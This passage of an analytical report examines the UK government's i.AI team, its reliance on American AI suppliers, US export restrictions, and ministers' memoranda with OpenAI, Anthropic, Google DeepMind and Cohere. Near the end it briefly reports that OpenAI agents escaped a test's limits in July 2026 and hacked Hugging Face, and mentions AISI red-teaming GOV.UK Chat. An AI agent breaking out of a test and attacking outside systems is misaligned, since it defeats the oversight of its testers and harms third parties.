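| An open-weight model on machines in UK hands | Works | Works | Works |
| Officials do the task by hand | Works, slowly | Works, slowly | Works, slowly |

The government's ability to swap models covers the first row and, with more effort, the second. Swapping would have been enough in June 2026, when the order applied to two models from one company. A ban on all American AI services is much less likely because it would badly damage the companies that sell them. Even the June order had a commercial cost, and an industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

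Delay is a more probable problem. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the US government's request. The Center for American Progress describes the American arrangements as an emerging licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. As of October 2026 the administration had not published its framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists as an unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a rule might hardly affect Consult, which ran on an ordinary GPT model that was already a year old when DSIT described it. It would hurt Extract more, because its developers want each new Gemini model as soon as possible for reading old maps and handwriting.

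i.AI's tools can also tolerate an interruption better than many services. If Consult stopped for eighteen days, a policy team could wait, or start reading. An official without Minute can take notes. But the last row of the table assumes that departments still employ people who know how to do the work and have time for it. The more successful Consult is, the fewer analysts a department will keep for consultations, and after some years the manual fallback may exist only on paper.

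Mike Bracken founded the Government Digital Service, which i.AI is now part of. In September 2026 he warned that Britain risked becoming "dangerously dependent" on a few foreign technology companies. In his view, institutions lose sovereignty "one reasonable decision at a time", and seldom in a crisis. Koopman reports him as speaking about businesses and public services in general, and he offered no evidence about i.AI. Even so, the team's history fits his description fairly well. It made sense to start with the best available model, to close Redbox once departments had Copilot, and to let Lex work through whatever assistant an official already has, but each step left a little more of the system with American suppliers.

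After the June order, Parliament's science committee said in a report of 7 July that the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were a sign that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" when it needs important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The closest official answer is a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, which ministers had announced before the report came out. It covers chips, computing power, procurement, skills and investment. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* reports that experts see it as a move from abstract policy to practical questions of national control. The plan would matter for i.AI if it paid for machines that could run an open-weight model whenever a rented one became unavailable. Somebody would also need to install the model on those machines and test it with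 the tool that would use it.

### Can a customer regulate its supplier?

Newton-Rex's main objection, which he made to The Guardian, was that the government can't effectively regulate AI companies while it builds them into its own workings as fast as it can. In 2025, for example, ministers were deciding whether copyright law should let AI companies train their models on writing, music and images unless the owner opts out. The companies already train on very large amounts of this work, often without paying for it. Elton John, Kate Bush, Tom Stoppard and many other artists opposed the idea. The newspaper described the opt-out as part of the data bill that Parliament passed that week, but it was a proposal in a separate consultation, and the bill only required ministers to report on the question. The decision was therefore still open when Newton-Rex spoke, which makes a conflict of interest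 more worrying.

A DSIT spokesperson replied that the government could use AI and remain free to regulate it, and compared the government to the NHS, which buys and regulates medicines.

The comparison is right in principle, because governments regulate many of the firms they buy from, including builders, banks and energy companies. Being a customer can help them regulate, because officials who use a product learn where it fails. i.AI's spending also gives the companies almost no financial hold over the government, since a bill of £50 per consultation is too small to be a reason to change copyright law in their favour.

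Recent events in the United States count against Newton-Rex's claim. The Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in 2026, and Commerce then forced two of the company's models off the market, even though Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency to use Mythos, as Chatham House notes. A state can clearly act against a company whose product it is using for sensitive work. Britain has less power over Anthropic because the company is American, and that would be true even if i.AI had never rented a model.

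The analogy is weaker when it comes to how medicines are regulated. The NHS buys drugs, but a separate agency, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, decides whether a company may sell them. It has its own scientists and legal duties, and a manufacturer has to show it trial data before the product reaches patients. Britain has no equivalent licence for large language models, and officials can't inspect what a supplier trained its model on. Turobov argues that governments can't properly check systems whose workings they see only with the supplier's consent, and the copyright dispute is about this hidden training data.

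DSIT also combined roles that the health system keeps more separate. In 2025 it housed i.AI, promoted the AI industry and oversaw the Intellectual Property Office, which handles copyright policy. The government abolished DSIT in July 2026 and split its work among several departments, which could separate the buyer from the regulator, depending on which department takes each function. But as part of the reform, a new taskforce reporting to the Prime Minister brings AI strategy, safety and industrial policy into one structure, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026).

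If a drug company leaves the British market in protest at a new rule, hospitals can use up their stock while they look for a substitute, but a rented model stops working at once. Being able to swap suppliers protects i.AI against a threat from one company. But a strict copyright rule would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together, since all three face similar complaints about their training data. If they all withheld their models from Britain, i.AI would have no American supplier left to switch to. That risk would give ministers a reason to hesitate over such a rule, which they would not have if Consult ran on a model the government kept itself.

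Dependence could plausibly soften regulation in this way, but Newton-Rex gave no case where it had. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes a shift in regulators' attitudes, attributes it to the pressure of the AI race, and presents public services as a good place to observe it. If that is correct, ministers are lenient towards AI companies mainly because they want investment and growth, and they adopt the companies' models for much the same reason. Closing i.AI's accounts with its suppliers would then do little to make the government regulate more strictly.

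## The government's agreements with AI companies and the dispute over their influence

Alongside i.AI's pay-as-you-go use of models, ministers have signed memoranda of understanding (MoUs) with several AI companies. These published statements of shared intentions are not legally binding, but campaigners and some MPs believe they give the companies influence over government and a head start on later sales.

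In a written answer to Parliament, *Government Departments* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, listed AI memoranda with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Cohere and Anthropic. Asked how many were with companies headquartered in Britain, he gave no number but said all five had "significant office presence or headquarters in the UK". Only Google DeepMind is headquartered in the UK, and the legal party to its memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

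### What the memoranda contain

DSIT made agreements with four AI companies in 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) in February. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), with a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses and governments, followed in June. Kyle and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) in July. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, signed the longest of the four, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which DSIT published in December.

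All four also cover work with the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

| | Anthropic | Cohere | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Signed 13 February 2025 | Published 16 June 2025 | Published 21 July 2025 | Published 11 December 2025 |
| Public services named | Online government information and services | Administration, health data, defence | Justice, defence and security, education, help with finding public services | Education, and public services in general |
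| What the company offers or may offer | Tools for start-ups and universities; data on how people use its models | Its newest models and expert support for research fellows | Help in finding uses for AI; skills workshops; a part in building data centres | Engineering help for departments and i.AI; early use of its science tools; a Gemini based on England's curriculum |
| What the government offers or may offer | Joint work on online services; British research strengths and data | Pilots with i.AI and the Government Digital Service | Joint projects across departments; a place in AI Growth Zones, areas chosen for data centres | Joint work with departments; help in choosing scientific datasets to prepare for AI |
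| Exchange with AISI | Continued joint research on abilities and risks | Possible joint research | Possible new programme for sharing technical information | Priority access to its frontier models; more sharing of information; joint research |
| Legal status | Voluntary, not binding, no end date | Voluntary, not binding, no end date | Voluntary, not binding, no end date | Voluntary, not binding, lasts 36 months |

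Most of these offers are tentative. OpenAI's agreement covers the most sensitive services, including justice and defence, but most of its plans for them are qualified with "may include". Cohere's promise of models for research fellows and Google DeepMind's promise of priority access for AISI are firmer.

DSIT's agreement with OpenAI set no targets and named nobody to check progress. Its agreement with Cisco, a network equipment maker, is also non-binding but more specific. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Cisco on AI opportunities* (2026), signed in June 2026, Cisco plans at least 60 student placements over four years, and a joint committee carries out quarterly reviews of the work in Barnsley, the first town to take part.

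### What an agreement can do without binding anyone

DSIT and OpenAI describe their memorandum as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", and add that it "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". The last phrase is clumsy, but it evidently means that the government remains free to buy from OpenAI or anyone else. DSIT's agreement with Google is worded more carefully. Under it, taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google DeepMind in any competition, and neither side intends to do anything that could create a conflict of interest in a later purchase.

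Such clauses mean the government owes the company nothing, but they do less to limit what the company learns. A minister's signature gives officials a reason to keep meeting the company's staff. In a pilot, its engineers find out what data a department holds, which old systems a new tool must connect to and what the security team will accept. A rival may learn all this only when the department publishes a tender. Procurement law requires public bodies to prevent suppliers they consult beforehand from gaining an unfair advantage, but it is hard to write down everything an engineer has learned in six months.

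The company also gains an endorsement that it can show to other governments, even if DSIT never buys anything. In return, the government gets free engineering advice and earlier knowledge of what new models can do, which could be useful to a team as small as i.AI.

### The memoranda and i.AI's tools

None of the four memoranda supplies i.AI with a model, and i.AI's main tools predate the relevant agreements. Redbox's prototype ran on Claude before Anthropic signed its memorandum. Two months before the OpenAI memorandum, DSIT described Consult as running on GPT-4o. Ministers announced the Gemini-based Extract six months before the Google DeepMind memorandum.

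DSIT named i.AI in two of the texts, those on Cohere and Google DeepMind. Cohere "may" work with the team on pilots, but none of the i.AI tools whose models are publicly known uses a Cohere model, and i.AI does not list Cohere's models as compatible with ThemeFinder. The link to Google DeepMind is more substantial, because Extract already uses Gemini and the company may now lend i.AI its engineers. If they help adapt a tool's prompts to Gemini, the tool will work better but become somewhat harder to move to another model, even if i.AI signs no contract.

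Google DeepMind and Google Cloud also agreed to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments. This looks more like a sales plan than a research partnership. If departments took it up, they would be buying a finished product, as they did with Copilot.

### From a memorandum to GOV.UK

Anthropic's memorandum has the clearest link to a product, GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public's questions from official guidance. An AI team in the Government Digital Service built the chatbot, separately from i.AI. An earlier version that the service tested with businesses in late 2024 ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. By October 2025, eight months after Kyle and Amodei signed the memorandum, the chatbot ran on Claude Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud.

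Anthropic gave advice and engineering support, according to the transparency record that DSIT published that month. DSIT entered the procurement type as "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle", but did not explain the term or give a price. It listed GOV.UK's existing search and menus as the alternatives and did not mention any other company's model. The trial had at most 2,000 users over four weeks.

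In January 2026 Anthropic announced that DSIT had selected it to help build and pilot a more ambitious GOV.UK assistant, meant to guide people through government processes step by step, starting with finding work and training. Anthropic calls the project "one of the first major outcomes" of its work with DSIT since the memorandum.

Anthropic therefore connects the agreement to the product. It is less clear whether the agreement decided the choice of supplier, since Claude may have been chosen because it did better in the team's tests. The move away from GPT-4o is also good evidence that the Government Digital Service can change models, at least before a tool has many users. It will be free to change again after the pilot, but by then Anthropic will have spent months working on the service, and a competitor would have to persuade officials to start over.

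### Google Cloud's free help

The agreement with Google Cloud made later purchases a more pressing question. On 9 July 2025 Google Cloud agreed to help public bodies move off old computer systems and to aim to train up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030, according to the UK government's *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of ‘ball and chain’ legacy*. Google DeepMind's staff would also advise government engineers.

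The government held no tender. *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that a government source told The Guardian this was because "no money was changing hands". A spokesperson told The Stack that the partnership "sits outside of the Procurement Act", although any contract that followed would have to comply with it. The spokesperson said Google's reward was "a visible position in the public sector market".

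Free training can lead to sales. Officials who learn to build on Google's cloud will find it the easiest to use for their next project. Engineers who help to move an old database will probably move it to the system they know. When a department later invites bids, Google may be the cheapest bidder, because other companies' prices have to include the cost of switching. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told Global Government Forum that such deals may look like "good value for money today, but they risk lock-in tomorrow".

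The Guardian cited Palantir, an American data company, as a precedent. Palantir began working for the government in 2020 for £1, and in 2023 it won a competition for a £330 million contract to provide an NHS data platform. Its case shows how a cheap start can help a company, but it is not evidence that the later competition was unfair.

Kyle argued that the deal would give the government more bargaining power. Hundreds of public bodies had been negotiating separately with large technology companies, and he wanted to negotiate for all of them at once. More than a quarter of public sector systems were out of date, and some were under contracts that made it difficult to move the data elsewhere. Google was also a small supplier to government. It had won £1 million of work under the G-Cloud 13 purchasing framework, compared with Amazon's £365 million, according to The Stack. Google's help could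 therefore reduce departments' dependence on Amazon, provided they do not come to depend on Google instead.

The training looks too limited to change much. It consists mainly of material on Google's existing free website, and civil servants can ignore it. The help with moving systems matters more, because a department that has moved its data will not want to move it again soon.

Google Cloud has made sales to the government since the agreement, though perhaps not because of it. Computer Weekly reported that the company's public contracts between 2023 and the agreement were worth at least £11.1 million, including one with DSIT worth nearly £4 million. CPBML (2025), the website of a small communist party, notes that the Ministry of Defence had given the company a £400 million contract by October 2025. Defence contracts of that size usually take many months to negotiate, so the talks probably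 began before the July agreement.

### Vague terms and public data

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, called the OpenAI memorandum "very thin on detail" and asked what public data the company would receive for training, according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*. Martha Dark, executive director of Foxglove, which campaigns and litigates against technology companies, argued that government data would have enormous commercial value to OpenAI. City AM's *Labour’s OpenAI deal lacks transparency* reports that digital rights groups objected that the memorandum lacked performance measures and a binding procurement process.

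A DSIT spokesperson replied that the partnership gives OpenAI no access to government datasets and that any purchase would go through the usual process. The published text supports DSIT on data, since it contains no right of access. The government also said that Google could not train models on government data under the cloud agreement. The complaint about vagueness is much stronger. DSIT published the terms, so anyone can see how little they commit either side to, but there is no regular public account of the meetings and pilots held under them.

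Supporters told City AM that an early agreement should leave room to develop. That was a fair defence in July 2025, but it weakens each year that DSIT publishes no list of what the partnership has produced.

### "Sovereign AI" from American companies

DSIT and OpenAI wrote that their partnership would help to build "sovereign AI in the UK". Megan Kirkwood, a researcher on competition in digital markets, found it ironic that an American company's technology would provide this, and expected the scheme to favour start-ups that build on OpenAI's models. Donald Campbell, who also works for Foxglove, makes a similar argument in *Keir Starmer’s Government is Sleepwalking Britain Into the Grip of Trump-Supporting Big*. He notes that OpenAI urged the White House in March 2025 to promote the worldwide adoption of American AI, and that the company's programme for other countries offers "sovereign" systems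 built in coordination with the US government.

The two sides use "sovereign" differently. In a letter to Onwurah's committee, Kendall (2025) defined sovereign capability as ensuring that Britain has "what it needs to become a global leader in AI", including data centres in Britain and support for British companies. An OpenAI data centre in the north of England would count towards sovereign capability in this sense, but it would not protect i.AI's tools from an American cutoff.

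Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?* gives the best argument for the government's approach, which is that a middle-sized country cannot match American or Chinese spending and so gains from dependable access to the leading laboratories. It then argues that Britain gave up too much for that access, even though it had enough talent and data to bargain harder. Turobov, at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, wants the state to build up domestic suppliers because access alone leaves the state dependent on whoever grants it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic supports this view, since the company's memorandum with DSIT did not keep its newest models available in Britain.

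Ministers reply that they are pursuing both. Besides the Sovereign AI Unit, Kendall listed up to £100 million to buy high-performing chips and other hardware from British start-ups, and £250 million for computing power that researchers and young companies can use for free. In December 2026 the Cabinet Office announced the first two winners of another scheme for British AI companies (*British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). None of i.AI's known tools runs on a British company's model yet.

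Non-binding promises also leave the government exposed when a company changes its mind. Technology companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft announced £31 billion of investment alongside a US–UK technology agreement in September 2025. OpenAI pulled out the following April (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). DSIT could not have used the OpenAI memorandum to stop the withdrawal.

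### Suppliers that the government also tests

AISI tests models from the same companies that supply the government. It has no legal power to demand access to them, so it relies on the companies' consent, and the memoranda are one way to get it. This makes Google DeepMind's promise of priority access valuable. AISI and Google DeepMind also have a separate research agreement covering joint publications and shared data, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

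Some of the companies also give money. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI under human control, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project amid questions over digital* (2026). That is about a fifth of the project's £27 million. The fund supports 60 projects in eight countries, so OpenAI is not paying for tests of its own models. But if AISI wants further grants and early access from OpenAI, it has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company.

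Working closely with the companies also makes AISI more useful to the government, which is their customer. AISI staff tried to make GOV.UK Chat misbehave before its public trial. They found it resilient overall but warned that no test could guarantee it would withstand every attack. AISI would probably do this work less well without access to the companies' engineers.

The weakness of voluntary commitments is that a company can limit its cooperation when the findings become inconvenient. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a later House of Commons letter, Onwurah asked Narayan, by then Minister for AI, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. A legal right to test models would let AISI keep its research partnerships without depending on them for access.

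### Documented and inferred influence

The best-documented connection between the companies and the government is Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic. Clifford advised the Prime Minister on AI and wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the January 2025 strategy that several of the memoranda are meant to deliver. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would run its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious science with public money.

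Officials had known of Clifford's new job since 31 July and had agreed safeguards, including keeping him out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, according to a letter from the science minister, McDonald (2026). Onwurah called the job a "clear conflict of interest" on 4 September, and Clifford decided two days later to step down. He said he did not want the new role to distract from ARIA's work, while The Guardian reported that MPs had forced him out (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). McDonald let him stay until 6 November and barred new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic in the meantime.

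Darling (2026) objects in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* that British start-ups must now compete for contracts with a lobbyist who knows every senior politician and official who matters. Anthropic also employs the former prime minister Rishi Sunak as an adviser. These appointments give the company access, but they do not show that it shaped the Action Plan, which Clifford finished about twenty months before he joined.

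Campbell criticises how often Kyle met Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and reports that Kyle offered to "advocate" for Amazon with the competition regulator, which was investigating the company at the time. In his speech at Google's London summit, Kyle defended such meetings as necessary for protecting children online, preparing for advanced AI and getting better prices. Those are good reasons to meet a company, but they do not justify offering to intervene with its regulator. The regulator later settled for voluntary commitments. Kyle's offer may have had nothing to do with that decision, and showing otherwise would require evidence of what he said to the regulator.

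Pressure from the US government is easier to trace than pressure through the memoranda. The US has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes, and in August 2026 the British government said it was willing to discuss its own digital tax, a 2% charge on large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. The tax was still in force in October. It affects Google and Amazon far more than it affects Anthropic or OpenAI. American officials had objected to it since 2020, long before DSIT signed any of these agreements.

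Kirkwood's larger fear is that a government taking advice from OpenAI will never regulate it properly. Britain still had no general AI law when Onwurah wrote to Narayan in September 2026. But ministers were already putting off such a law before Kyle signed the memorandum with OpenAI, so the memorandum cannot have started the delay, though it may have given them another reason to prolong it.
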